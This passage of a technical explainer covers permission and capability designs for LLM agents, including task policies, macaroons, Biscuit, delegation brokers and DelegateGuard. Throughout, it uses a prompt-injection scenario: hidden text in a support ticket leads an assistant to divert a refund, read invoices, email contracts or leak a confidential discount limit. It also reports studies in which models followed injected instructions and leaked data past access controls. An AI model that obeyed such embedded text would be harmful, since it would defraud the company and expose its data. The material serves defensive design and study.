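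They then tested Progent, AC4A and three other defences. Permission Assistant is the learned predictor described earlier, here without any user history. CaMeL tracks where the values in a call came from. Auto mode is a setting in Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in which a classifier decides on each call. All five depend on a language model for their decisions, and these results are for Anthropic's Sonnet-5:

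| Defence | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 0.0810 | 96.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | 0.0895 | 70.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 0.1026 | 90.2% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | 0.1113 | 71.5% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 0.3009 | Not measured | 92.4% | 89.0% |

Progent and AC4A have nearly the same leakage, but Progent doesn't reduce task completion, while AC4A reduces it by 35 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from how Ajar ran AC4A. Sharma and Grossman expect refusals and let the user add permissions as the task proceeds, but in Ajar a model wrote the permissions once, from the request and the tool descriptions.

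The order of the first four defences is uncertain because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Auto mode is clearly looser than the others. Results also varied between runs with identical input. AC4A's leakage ranged from 0.0962 to 0.1364 over three runs, and across the five defences, repeated runs produced the same decision in 91% to 98% of cases. Ana could therefore make the same request on two days and get different policies.

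The rent task shows where the remaining leakage comes from. Progent and AC4A allowed the correct change to 1,200, but they would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0 or 0.01. CaMeL refused all three amounts, while Permission Assistant allowed only the correct one.

Leakage can fall with a weaker model because the policies block useful calls along with harmful ones. With the smaller Haiku-4.5, AC4A's leakage fell to 0.0896, but its policies were less suited to the tasks, so it allowed only 60.9% of needed calls and task completion fell to 39.2%.

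Permission Assistant's leakage fell to 0.0217 when it had a history of earlier decisions to learn from. However, that history came from Ajar's own correct answers to other tasks. Real users' histories would include the oversharing that the earlier study found.

#### What Progent's updates contribute

To measure the effect of the updates, Sharma and colleagues stopped Progent from changing its first policy as results arrived. Leakage rose from 0.1026 to 0.1605, while the share of needed calls that the policy allowed fell only slightly, from 90.2% to 88.8%. The updates had removed permissions that the tasks did not need, for example by limiting a tool to the record the agent had just found. With Haiku-4.5, stopping the updates raised leakage from 0.1312 to 0.1622.

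A company that bans updates because the model reads untrusted text would lose this benefit. Automatically applying updates that restrict permissions and refusing any that expand them may be a better compromise, although some tasks will then fail. Ajar only replays correct sequences, so the experiment does not cover updates made after an attacker has diverted the planner. The updates also made Progent less consistent. It allowed 16 legitimate calls at one point in a task and refused them at another, though both points were part of valid ways to do the task.

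#### How far to trust the scores

AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of Ajar's labels for needed and unneeded calls. The rest follow from Ajar's rules, which count a call as unneeded if it reaches the right result with a tool that the benchmark's solution does not use. Much of what Permission Assistant allows is low-risk, so with equal weights its leakage would be 0.2070, more than Progent's 0.1695. Ajar's lead researcher also wrote AC4A, but AC4A did poorly, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

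Sharma and colleagues could not test whether lower leakage prevents more attacks, because AgentDojo's standard attack no longer worked on their agent even without a defence. Leakage measures what an attacker could use if a planner did follow an injection.

### When there is no single smallest set

Applying least privilege requires knowing which of two permission sets is smaller, and Xu argued in October 2026 that for some tasks we cannot tell. Xu compares the operations that each set allows, and counts one set as smaller only if the other allows everything in it and more. Two sets can both be sufficient for a task while each allows an operation that the other doesn't, so neither is smaller.

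One example is reading the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. Either of two permissions is enough:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Services covered | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| bigquery | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| cloud-platform.read-only | 565 | 27 | 61 |

The last column is Xu's estimate, based mainly on the type of web request, which may explain why a "read-only" permission appears to allow changes. A company most worried about stolen data might choose the first permission because it covers fewer services, while one more worried about damage might choose the second.

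Xu found no unique smallest set of permissions for 3.2% of tasks on Google's services and for 30% to 33% on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to data in Microsoft 365. Xu generated these tasks from the companies' published permission tables, so the rates in real work could differ. The alternatives for a task can also allow very different amounts of access. For one Graph task, one alternative allows access to 355 endpoints and the other to 11, yet Microsoft gives both the same privilege level.

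A program such as MiniScope still returns one answer, but its cost model determines which risk the company accepts. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permissions. Leaving the choice to a model is less transparent. When Xu asked six models to pick the option with the least additional authority, 99.0% of their choices were formally minimal, but only 74.1% allowed the fewest operations.

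An enforcement point can avoid much of the problem because it is not limited to the permissions a vendor offers. The company could give the assistant the bigquery permission and have the enforcement point refuse every call except the one that reads the project's description. The assistant could then perform only that operation, as long as the planner cannot use the underlying credential directly.

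### Asking a person to approve

A person can say whether they want a particular action, information that no policy contains. When a reviewer checked Progent's first policy and every expansion of it, none of the attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. But Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness, who never grants unrestricted payments and always rejects a malicious recipient. Ana has other work to do and may not review policies as carefully.

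One vendor reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, which Parkinson and colleagues cite as a sign that people approve requests in order to make progress. The figure alone does not establish this, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. The user study on data sharing gives more direct evidence. When the simulated assistant asked for data that did not belong in the task, the share of participants who chose "share always" fell from about 83% to 74%. Some participants noticed the mistake, but most still granted automatic access.

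Approval works better if prompts are rare and specific. Progent's solver helps keep them rare, since restrictions take effect without a prompt. To keep them specific, the enforcement point should write each prompt from the proposed call and the company's records. If the planner writes the explanation, the hidden text can influence that too. "Allow the assistant to issue a refund?" describes both the correct refund and the diverted one, while "Refund $450 to an account that is not the customer's original card?" gives Ana a reason to refuse.

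The user may also be the wrong person to grant the planner's permissions. Sharma and Grossman note that in a company, supervisors or a legal department could grant them instead. Ana knows which customer she meant to help, but someone in Finance may be better able to judge an unusual payment. As long as the payment service still checks Ana's rights, no one can raise a refund above her $500 limit by approving a task policy.

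### The refund under a task policy

For ticket 812, a suitable policy would allow the assistant to:

- read ticket 812 and account record 77
- refund up to $120 to the original card
- email the customer named in the account record

The refund amount should come from Ana, and the card and email address from company records that the assistant cannot edit. If she writes only "deal with ticket 812", someone has to read the ticket to learn the amount. If a model did this, the customer could write part of the policy. The company could instead have Ana confirm the amount before the refund goes out.

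| Harmful act | What the task policy checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice read | The policy lists no invoices | Refused |
| The diverted refund | The destination is not the original card, and $450 is above $120 | Refused |
| The contract email | The policy lists no contracts, and the recipient is not the customer | Refused |
| The leaked note | The record and the recipient are both permitted | Succeeds |

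The policy blocks the contract email, but Ana can still use the assistant to send a contract tomorrow, because that request would get its own policy. The policy does not stop the note from being leaked, because the leak consists of two calls that the task needs. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the least privilege for a task.

Limiting the returned data could stop this particular leak. If the assistant receives record 77 without the discount limit, it can't disclose that limit. But if Ana asks it to work out a refund within the limit, the planner has to both read the number and write to the customer.

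## Capabilities: authority that travels with the request

The task policy for ticket 812 works only at the enforcement point that stores it. Suppose Ana's assistant hands the refund to a sub-agent that another team runs and that calls the payment service directly. That call bypasses the policy unless someone copies the policy to the new route. In a capability-based design, the request carries the limits in a form that the payment service can check and the sub-agent cannot loosen.

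### Permission lists and capabilities

A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants a specific right to it. A program can get one only by creating the resource or by receiving the capability from someone who already holds it. The usual alternative is a permission list, or access control list, which a system keeps with each resource to record who may do what. When a request arrives, the system identifies the requester and checks the list.

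Textbooks often present these as two views of one table:

| | Payment service | Sales contracts | Finance invoices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Refund up to $500 | Read | No access |
| Her colleague in Finance | No access | No access | Read |

Permission lists store each column of the access table with its resource, while capability systems store each row with the person or program that holds the rights. In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) argue that the two are not equivalent, because the table shows who has which rights at one moment but not how programs refer to resources or how rights are transferred.

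With a permission list, the caller identifies a resource by a name that carries no authority, such as a file name or an account number, and the system finds the authority separately. A capability can both identify the resource and carry the authority to use it.

A permission list must also name each user or program it gives rights to. Administrators can maintain such a list for employees, but not easily for programs that start and stop all day. In practice, they give rights to user accounts, so every program gets all the rights of the user who runs it. A capability system can give each running program its own rights, which suits a sub-agent that exists only long enough to issue one refund.

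### Naming a file and supplying the right to write to it

Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file because the user supplied only the file's name and the compiler used its own permission to write to it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and a user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A user who may not write to the billing file has no capability for it to give, and so cannot make the compiler overwrite it by typing its name.

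Miller and colleagues use the term "ambient authority" for rights that a program exercises without selecting them. When a Unix program tries to open a file, it presents no particular credential, and the system allows the request if the user's account has permission. Passing Ana's identity to the payment service has a similar effect. The orchestration layer attaches her token to every refund call, so a call that uses an account number the customer typed into a ticket also carries her authority.

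Under Hardy's rule, whoever names the destination of a refund would also have to supply the right to send money there. The company could apply this rule by making the refund tool accept only a payee capability, which the payment service creates for the card used in the original purchase. The hidden text in ticket 812 contains an account number but no payee capability, so the diverted refund would fail. The protection would disappear if the assistant also had a tool that used Ana's authority to turn any account number into a payee capability.

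### Objections about confinement, revocation and audit

Critics of capabilities have long argued that nobody can stop a holder from passing one on. In 1984, W. E. Boebert described a system with two security levels. A high-level program may read low-level files but must not write to them, so that secrets cannot leak downwards. A low-level program has a capability to write to a low-level file, and it stores that capability in the file. The high-level program reads the file, obtains the capability and can then copy secrets into the file.

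Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can send capabilities wherever they can send data. Most capability systems, including KeyKOS, which Hardy helped to build, keep the two separate. In these systems, a program can pass a capability only to a program it already has a capability to reach, so administrators can confine a group of programs by giving them no connection to programs outside the group.

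Another objection is that nobody can take a capability back. Miller and colleagues accept that this is literally true but show how to revoke the access it gives. Ana's session could give the assistant a capability for a forwarder, a small program that passes requests on to the payment service, instead of one for the service itself. When she cancels the task, the forwarder stops passing requests on. The assistant and any sub-agent that received a copy still hold the capability, but it no longer does anything. Miller and Shapiro argue in *Paradigm Regained* that earlier "proofs" of this weakness left out such arrangements because they considered only which program had access to what.

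Peter Gutmann (2015) objected to these replies in a mailing-list discussion of the 2003 paper, arguing that one can "demolish" any myth by choosing examples carefully and offering solutions that need not work in practice. Jerry Leichter, quoted by Frantz (2015) in the same discussion, complained that the paper answers criticisms of capabilities by extending the capability model. Leichter's complaint has some force for AI agents, because few of the services they call run on systems like KeyKOS. Those services mostly exchange signed tokens over a network.

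Miller and colleagues concede that both objections hold when capabilities behave like keys that anyone can copy, and they put signed certificates in this group. A signed token is a string of characters, so it can appear in an email, a log or a planner's output. If the orchestration layer shows the planner a refund token, hidden text could get the planner to email it to an attacker. The orchestration layer should therefore keep the tokens and give the planner only a short label for each, such as "refund for ticket 812".

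The 2003 paper does not discuss auditing. A permission list shows in one place who can read Finance invoices, but there is no equivalent list for capabilities that holders may copy and pass on. A service that receives a valid capability also may not know who sent it. Designers can deal with this by recording each handover in the token or by sending every handover through a component that keeps a log.

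### Ana, her assistant and a refund sub-agent

Macaroons are signed tokens whose authority a holder can narrow but not widen. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed them at Google for services that share data across the web (*Macaroons*, 2014). A macaroon contains an identifier and a list of conditions, called caveats, that a request must meet. Its signature comes from HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code that doesn't reveal the key.

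Suppose the payment service has a secret key K and creates a macaroon for Ana's session with the identifier id. The first code is

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Each caveat then produces a new code, with the previous code as the key:

| Holder | Caveats added at this step | Signature in the token |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's session | Amount at most $500 | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, caveats) |
| Assistant | Amount at most $120, original card only | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, caveats) |
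| Refund sub-agent | Expires in two minutes | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, caveats) |

Every token contains the full list of caveats but only the latest signature. If the sub-agent deletes the expiry time, it needs s₂ to make the shorter list valid, but it cannot calculate s₂ from s₃. When the refund request arrives, the payment service starts from K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with the signature. It then checks the request against every caveat. The sub-agent cannot raise its limit by adding "amount at most $1,000" to the list, because the earlier limits still apply.

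If A(c) is the set of actions that token c permits, then

A(c₃) ⊆ A(c₂) ⊆ A(c₁)

where c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the tokens of Ana's session, the assistant and the sub-agent. Security engineers call this narrowing attenuation.

No token in the chain can permit more than the one before it, but a token may still permit more than the task needs. The orchestration layer should therefore add the $120 and original-card caveats before the planner reads ticket 812. If it instead waited and took the destination from the planner's proposal, the hidden text could determine which account receives the money. The orchestration layer should also give the sub-agent the narrowed token, because a copy of the assistant's own token would work too and would stay valid longer.

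A caveat can also require proof from another service. For example, the payment service could require a fresh statement from the company's approval service that Ana has confirmed the refund. Birgisson and colleagues suggest using these third-party caveats for audit and revocation too. A request would then succeed only if a logging service had recorded it, or only if a revocation service confirmed that the token was still valid.

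#### Biscuit

Only a service that has K can verify a macaroon. If the company puts a gateway in front of the payment service, the gateway must either send each token to the payment service for verification or hold a copy of K, which would also let it create tokens.

Biscuit, which the hosting company Clever Cloud introduced in *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), avoids this by using public-key signatures. Anyone with the issuer's public key can verify a token, but creating one requires the issuer's private key. According to Biscuit's documentation, a holder can narrow a token without contacting anyone, and the conditions are written in a logic language. The Eclipse Foundation now hosts the project and lists tooling for version 3.3 of the format, dated August 2025.

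#### Cancelling a token

Birgisson and colleagues describe four ways to revoke authority in credential-based systems. The issuer can make tokens expire within seconds, require recent proof that a token is still valid, consult an outside record such as a revocation list, or split authority among several credentials that the holder must collect afresh.

Biscuit tokens can expire, but cancelling one early requires a record kept outside the token. Each block of a token, meaning the part added at one step, has its own revocation identifier, according to the code documentation on docs.rs. The company could therefore cancel the assistant's block, and every token derived from it, without interrupting the rest of Ana's session.

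No revocation method can reverse a refund that has already gone out. UCAN, another design for tokens that holders can pass on, recommends relying first on short expiry times and narrow rights. Its specification describes revocation as a manual remedy that may limit later misuse but cannot undo actions such as sending an email.

### Token exchange at each step

Ana's authority could follow the same route through token exchange, defined in RFC 8693. The assistant would ask the authorization server for a narrower token, and the sub-agent's token would need another exchange. In the mailing-list thread *Comparing capability systems*, Alan Karp (2026) observes that exchange is the basic way to pass on limited authority when tokens are random strings, as OAuth tokens can be. Such a token contains no list of conditions that a holder could add to.

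| | Token exchange | Macaroon or Biscuit |
|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the authority | The authorization server | The current holder |
| Contact with a server | Once per step | None |
| Can the new token be wider? | Depends on the server's policy | No |
| Can someone refuse the handover? | Yes, the server | Not at that moment, though the service can refuse the later call |
| Effect of a recent cut in Ana's rights | The server can apply it at the next exchange | None, unless the service checks again |

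Inside one company, being able to narrow a token without a server helps fairly little. The authorization server is usually reachable, and an exchange takes little time compared with the planner's own processing. The exchange also gives the company a record of each handover and a chance to refuse it. Macaroons are useful because narrowing them doesn't depend on someone having written the server's policy correctly. Macaroons also help when the sub-agent belongs to another organisation that cannot use the company's authorization server.

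### A broker for chains of agents

The authorization broker by Dantuluri and Sundi combines the two methods. It signs its tokens with HMAC, as macaroons do, and handles every handover as a token exchange. The program is about 160 lines of Python.

Each agent first proves its workload identity, a credential that belongs to one running program. When the assistant delegates the refund to a sub-agent, the broker issues a short-lived token with narrower rights, tied to the sub-agent's workload identity. The sub-agent can pass the token on only through the broker. The broker also checks every tool call and records the chain of delegation in a tamper-evident log. Cancelling a token also cancels every token derived from it.

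Dantuluri and Sundi measured how much an attacker could do with a compromised sub-agent. They built an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions, each a combination of a tool and a resource, and generated 2,000 random delegation scenarios. When all agents shared one broad token, the sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in every scenario. With the broker, it could perform an average of 1.5.

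Both figures follow from the design. A single shared token permits every action, and 1.5 is the average number of actions in the tasks that the simulation delegated. If the environment had twice as many tools, the sub-agent could still perform only the actions in its task. Dantuluri and Sundi rightly emphasize this limit more than the size of the reduction. The simulation cannot show how narrowly a real orchestration layer would define a task, which determines how much protection the company gets.

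The attacks on the broker itself are a better test of the code. Dantuluri and Sundi tried 11, including removing a caveat, submitting a malformed one, delegating a token that the agent did not hold and using a token whose parent they had revoked. All failed. The broker also rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, but guessing a valid HMAC is so unlikely that this mainly tests for mistakes in how the broker reads tokens.

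On a laptop, checking a call took about 2.6 microseconds and exchanging a token took about 5.4. A broker on a separate server would add network time, which would probably be much longer than either.

The attack succeeded in one test, as expected from the design, because the broker accepts a stolen token from an attacker who also has the workload identity it belongs to. An attacker who takes over the machine where the sub-agent runs might obtain both. Prompt injection requires no theft, because a manipulated sub-agent presents its own token under its own identity. The limits on what the token permits are then the only protection left, so if it permits refunds without restricting their destination, the diverted refund goes through.

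### DelegateGuard

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, keep the capabilities in a table outside the model. Agents hold only identifiers that point to entries in the table, and a monitor checks each proposed action against the right entry. Because the monitor also checks which agent is asking, a copied identifier is useless to another agent. Each entry contains a grant:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

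For the refund sub-agent, the grant could look like this:

| Field | Meaning | Value for the sub-agent |
|---|---|---|
| h | Holder | Refund sub-agent |
| p | Purpose | ticket812/refund |
| L | Kinds of data it may move | Payment details |
| O | Operations | Issue refund |
| S | Sinks, the places where data or money may go | Original card |
| d | How many further handovers it may start | 0 |
| r | Revoked? | No |

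The monitor permits an action only if every field matches and nobody has revoked the grant or any grant above it. An agent can create a grant for another agent if the new purpose falls within that of its own grant, the three sets add nothing to those in its own grant, and the remaining depth is smaller. The sub-agent in the example has a depth of 0, so it cannot delegate.

#### Purpose, onward delegation and revocation

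Purposes are text strings, so "ticket812/refund" counts as part of "ticket812". The agent states a purpose with each proposed action, and a manipulated planner can state the expected one. In the tests, attackers who did this gained nothing because the limits on data and sinks still applied. The purpose field by itself would therefore do little to stop the diverted refund, which is refused because the sink is limited to the original card.

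The monitor enforces the limits on onward delegation when an agent requests a new grant, before the next agent acts. Suppose the assistant follows the hidden text and tries to create a helper that may write to an outside address. The monitor refuses the grant because that address isn't among the assistant's own sinks.

Revocation applies when Ana cancels the task while the sub-agent's job is still queued. If the sub-agent later tries to issue the refund, the monitor blocks the attempt because the grant above it has been revoked. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared DelegateGuard with a fixed list of permitted tools. The list allowed all five actions that came after a cancellation and all five that sent the wrong kind of data to a permitted place, while DelegateGuard blocked all ten.

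#### What the tests found

The main tests cover five kinds of office work, such as sorting email and reviewing code. Combining these with three routes for the injected text and three kinds of violation gives 45 attacks, each with a matching legitimate action. DelegateGuard blocked every attack and allowed every legitimate action. Tran-Truong and colleagues treat this as a check that the program follows its specification, since any monitor with these rules would produce the same results.

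They also gave the injected text to two small open models. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and the monitor blocked every proposal. Both models are much weaker than those a company would probably use in 2026, so the rates are weak evidence of how current planners would behave, but the monitor's decisions don't depend on those rates.

In longer conversations, where agents exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal, data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it. All nine leaks occurred in code review, where the agent's legitimate job was to post a comment that outsiders could read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that any monitor that checks neither the content nor the length of a message must allow such leaks. If it permits a harmless comment, it also permits one containing a secret, because it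 cannot distinguish the two.

The results also depend on the first grant. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one convenient outside address to it, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and only those that relied on revoked authority still failed. The prototype generates that grant from fixed templates for each kind of work. Someone at Ana's company would have to write and maintain such templates, much as they would task policies.

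Data labels have a similar weakness. In the intended design, the email or customer system attaches a label to each piece of data, and agents cannot remove it. Some of the tests instead let the agent declare the labels, so a manipulated agent could send a secret and declare no label. A company would also need to preserve the labels through every summary and translation for the limits on data to offer much protection.

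### Passing on an approval

Sub-agents exchange messages as well as authority. The refund sub-agent might receive the message "Finance has approved $450 to the new account" from an agent that had no right to approve anything.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate the right to deliver a message, the right to approve an action and the ability to request it. In their example, an agent receives a false claim that someone has approved a $100 expense payment. The payment tool requires signatures from approvers and verifies them itself. In trials with invalid signatures, the Nemotron model still requested the protected action 52.1% of the time and the Llama model 54.2%. The tool carried out none of these requests.

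A valid signature does not make the claim true, however. In a further test with one model, a false claim passed when a compromised approver had signed it. Zhu and colleagues measure this risk by the smallest number of approvers that an attacker must compromise:

κ(x) = min |Q|

Here x is the action, and Q ranges over the groups whose signatures are enough to authorize it. The value is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if the rule requires any two of three approvers.

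Ana's company could therefore require two signatures for unusual refunds, but the approvers need to be independent for this to work well. If both are language models that read ticket 812, the same hidden text might lead both to approve the refund, and the second signature would add little protection.

### Where each design works better

#### Existing systems and administration

Identity-based access usually fits a company's systems better, because its services already have accounts, permission lists and often OAuth. Madden (2024) lists drawbacks of macaroons, including that they have no standard and that many developers dislike a widely used library for them. He also asks whether a company that will adopt only a limited amount of new technology wants to include something that is not "boring". Birgisson and colleagues acknowledge that older certificate systems were at least as expressive as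 macaroons, and that cloud services hardly used them.

Permission lists are also easier to review. Ana's manager can change her refund limit in one record, and an auditor can see who has access to invoices. With capabilities, the company has to record each token it issues and set sensible limits on it. But it doesn't have to create an account for every short-lived sub-agent or add each one to the payment service's list.

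#### Revocation

A capability with a $500 ceiling keeps that ceiling until it expires or someone revokes it, whereas a limit that the payment service looks up at each refund stays current. Capabilities make it easier to cancel a single delegation, since the company can stop the refund sub-agent without affecting Ana's account or her other tasks. An impersonation token makes that harder because it identifies only Ana to the service.

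#### Several organisations

Suppose an outside firm issues the company's card refunds. Under the identity-based design, the firm must recognise Ana's identity provider and know what a salesperson may do. If the request instead includes a capability issued by the firm's own service, that capability specifies what is permitted, and the firm can check it without knowing who Ana is.

Birgisson and colleagues give an example in which the two organisations share even less. The owner of a private image emails a link that works only for members of a group that a different service manages. The recipient must present fresh proof of membership from that service. The service that stores the image does not need a copy of the member list.

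### Choosing the wrong capability

A planner that holds several capabilities can use any of them. With n capabilities,

reach = A(c₁) ∪ … ∪ A(cₙ)

where A(cᵢ) is the set of actions that capability cᵢ permits. If Ana asks the assistant to handle ten tickets in one session, it may hold ten refund capabilities, each for a different customer's card. The hidden text in ticket 812 could lead the planner to use the capability for another ticket and refund a customer who is owed nothing. The payment service would find the request valid.

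Miller and colleagues also warn that a program can become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds to gain access, even though the capabilities are separate. An orchestration layer would make this mistake if it responded to a refusal by trying the planner's other tokens. The layer should record the purpose of each capability on receipt and attach only the one that belongs to the current ticket.

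The ticket number must then come from the session, not from the planner's output. It is safer to start a new planner for each ticket and give it only that ticket's capabilities, so that text in one ticket can't affect refunds for the others. This costs more to run and does not suit tasks such as comparing several complaints.

The same problem arises when delegations merge. Surapani and colleagues point out that authority among agents can branch and merge instead of following a simple chain. If a refund sub-agent serves both Ana's assistant and one in Finance, it holds authority from both, much as Hardy's compiler did. Each token permits no more than its parent, but together they permit more than either assistant could do alone.

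### Using identity and capabilities together

A company can use identity to decide what Ana may delegate and a capability to carry the part that one task needs. When she asks for the refund, the authorization server checks her sign-in and issues a token for $120 to the original card. The sub-agent receives a narrower version. Before paying, the payment service checks the token's conditions and looks up Ana's current limit:

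reach ⊆ A(capabilities held) ∩ A(user, now)

The company can do this without replacing OAuth. Madden shows that a macaroon can carry standard OAuth fields as caveats, including the scope, audience, expiry time and the key a token belongs to. If someone adds another expiry time, the service applies the earliest one.

Consider the diverted refund, and also the legitimate $120 refund in a case where Ana's manager has lowered her limit to $100 since the task began:

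| What the payment service checks | $450 to another account | $120 after the limit falls to $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's identity and current limit | Succeeds if the limit is still $500 | Refused |
| A capability for refunds up to $500 | Succeeds | Succeeds until the token expires |
| A capability for $120 to the original card | Refused | Succeeds until the token expires |
| The $120 capability and Ana's current limit | Refused | Refused |

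Hardy wanted capabilities to be the foundation of a system, not an addition to traditional mechanisms. He wrote that some systems that mixed the two suffered more from the combined disadvantages than they gained from the combined advantages. The combined design does have two sets of rules to maintain, and when it refuses a legitimate refund, someone has to find out which set was responsible. But a company that already depends on accounts and permission lists cannot easily replace them, and neither check alone gives the right answer in both columns.

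The assistant in this design receives no capability for invoices or contracts, so the invoice read and the contract email fail as well. But it needs capabilities to read account record 77 and write to the customer, and with those two it can still leak the note.

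## Harm done with permitted calls

Ana's assistant can leak the internal discount limit with two calls that her task needs. It reads account record 77, which includes the limit, and then emails the customer a confirmation. Hidden text in ticket 812 could get the planner to add a sentence stating the limit. The email's content would then be wrong, even though Ana has the right to send it and it goes to the right customer through the usual tool.

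Narrower permissions cannot fix this because the correct email and the harmful one need the same permissions. An output monitor can instead search each outgoing message for the secret. Tran-Truong and colleagues compared such a monitor with DelegateGuard, their capability system, in complete office workflows. The monitor stopped every leak but let only 20% of the legitimate tasks finish, because many tasks must pass on confidential data, for example from a customer record to an internal note. With DelegateGuard, all the tasks finished, but data leaked in 20% of the attacked runs.

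Their monitor's task was also easier than a real monitor's would be, since it only had to find a planted marker. If the discount limit is 15%, a monitor that blocks emails containing "15" would stop one that promises the money within 15 days but miss one that puts the limit at "a bit under a sixth".

When Tran-Truong and colleagues treated every legitimate destination as internal, DelegateGuard's leaks stopped. A company can therefore concentrate on messages sent outside the company. For a routine refund confirmation, ordinary code could put the customer's name and the amount into a fixed template, which leaves no room for the note. But a template would not work for a reply to an unusual complaint, which needs the planner's own wording.

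### Forty refunds of $500

Checks on single calls also ignore totals. Ana may refund up to $500, so a planner under an attacker's control could issue 40 refunds of $500 and cost the company $20,000 without once exceeding her limit. A cumulative limit L adds the earlier amounts to the new one:

allow refund n only if a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ ≤ L

With a daily limit of $1,000, the third $500 refund fails.

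This check needs a record of earlier refunds that is kept outside the planner. Otherwise, an attacker could use hidden text to convince the planner that the total is still zero, or the figure could be lost when a long session is summarized. The record must also outlast the session. If the company starts a new planner for each ticket, the planner's own counter restarts every time, and 40 tickets can still produce 40 refunds. The company should therefore keep one total per employee, and perhaps another for the whole refund desk. However, a tight limit blocks legitimate refunds on a day with many complaints, and an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose.

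*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a policy language and a monitor for permissions that run out. In its example, an agent should send the public part of a private report to Alice, at most once. The user's permissions and a separate ceiling for the application each allow one send, and the monitor counts the send against both limits before the mail tool runs. The attempt still counts if the tool fails, because the email may have gone out before the error, so an agent would need new permission to retry.

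Agenra's quotas count uses, but a rule can also restrict an argument to a range. For example, permitting three refunds of up to $120 each caps the total at $360. The proofs behind Agenra assume that calls arrive one at a time. If two refunds arrive together, both could be checked against the old total and approved, so the company's software has to check and update the total in a single step.

Permissions that run out are also harder to change safely. Suppose the monitor searches a list of permissions in order and uses the first that fits. The first entry permits one refund to customer B, and the second permits one to customer A. An administrator widens the first entry to cover either customer, which looks harmless. If the assistant then refunds A first, that refund uses up the widened entry. The remaining entry covers only A, so B's legitimate refund fails and A can receive a second one.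 Shivakumar and colleagues, whose version of this example concerns deleting files, built a check for such mistakes and tried it on 51 policy changes they had written themselves. It approved all 21 that kept every existing workflow intact and none of the 30 that broke one.

A change can be unsafe even if it keeps existing workflows intact. For example, raising the limit on sending the report from one to two breaks no existing workflow, but it allows the report to be sent twice.

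### Disclosures that add up

Money is the easier case because amounts can be added. Suppose a customer asks Ana's assistant for a discount of 10%, then 12%, then 16%, and it agrees to the first two and declines the third. The customer can infer that the discount limit is between 12% and 16%, even though no single reply contains it.

Surapani and colleagues call this aggregation inference and compare it to an old problem in databases, where someone combines several harmless statistical queries to work out a protected value. An assistant that reads a person's calendar, location, email and contacts may infer a relationship that none of them reveals alone. In their review of 89 sources, limiting such combinations is the least satisfied of seven requirements for authorizing agents. Eight of the ten families of mechanisms they rated did not address this requirement, and the other two, information-flow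 control and tokens that record provenance, addressed it in part.

That finding concerns information, so companies may still have ways to cap refunds. It also covers only the sources in the review. Still, Agenra's counters would not close the gap, because how much three permitted emails reveal depends on what they contain. Surapani and colleagues list query budgets, limits on purpose and human approval of sensitive conclusions as directions for research, not as solutions.

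### Permissions that combine across agents

Agents can also do harm together even if a review of each one's permissions would find nothing wrong. If the company splits Ana's assistant into a ticket agent that can only correct records and a refund agent that can only pay the card on record, hidden text can still make the ticket agent replace the card number in record 77 before a refund is requested. The refund agent then pays the attacker while following its rules exactly.

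Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to search for such pairs before deployment. The method draws a link from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It treats messages as a link in both directions, because even a reply to a delegated task can carry injected text. To judge how serious a link is, the method measures how far apart in the company the two agents' actions can be:

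d = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

Here D is the depth of the smallest organisational unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor from 1 to 2 for their sensitivity. For resources in different departments, the smallest common unit is the whole company, so D is 0 and the distance is F/2. Within one department, D is at least 1 and the distance is at most F/8. The method keeps a link if the greatest distance between the relevant actions reaches a threshold the company chooses. An agent's effective autonomy then includes the actions of every agent it can reach through these links.

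With a threshold of 0.5, the method would flag the two refund agents if the records belonged to Sales and the payment system to Finance. If both belonged to one department, the distance could not exceed 0.25, and the method would miss the attack. Parisel acknowledges that the distance measures organisational span, not how severe an operation is. The method is better suited to finding unexpected connections in a large company than to confirming that a pair of agents is safe. Parisel illustrates it on a model company but does not test it on a real one.

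Attackers have exploited links between agents in experiments. In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) attacked a common arrangement in which a central agent, the orchestrator, divides a task among specialised agents. A single injected text compromised several agents and leaked sensitive data despite the system's access control. Models with and without step-by-step reasoning were vulnerable, and the attacker did not need inside knowledge of the system. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who later rebuilt the set-up in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that text in public data caused a database agent to query a private database. Access control did not stop the query because the agent had access to that database.

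### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

All the attacks described so far depend on an outsider's text influencing what an agent does. The main defense is to restrict that influence, so that hidden text in a ticket cannot determine which call the agent makes and data from a confidential record cannot reach the wrong person. The software does this with provenance labels, which record where each piece of data came from and who may receive it.

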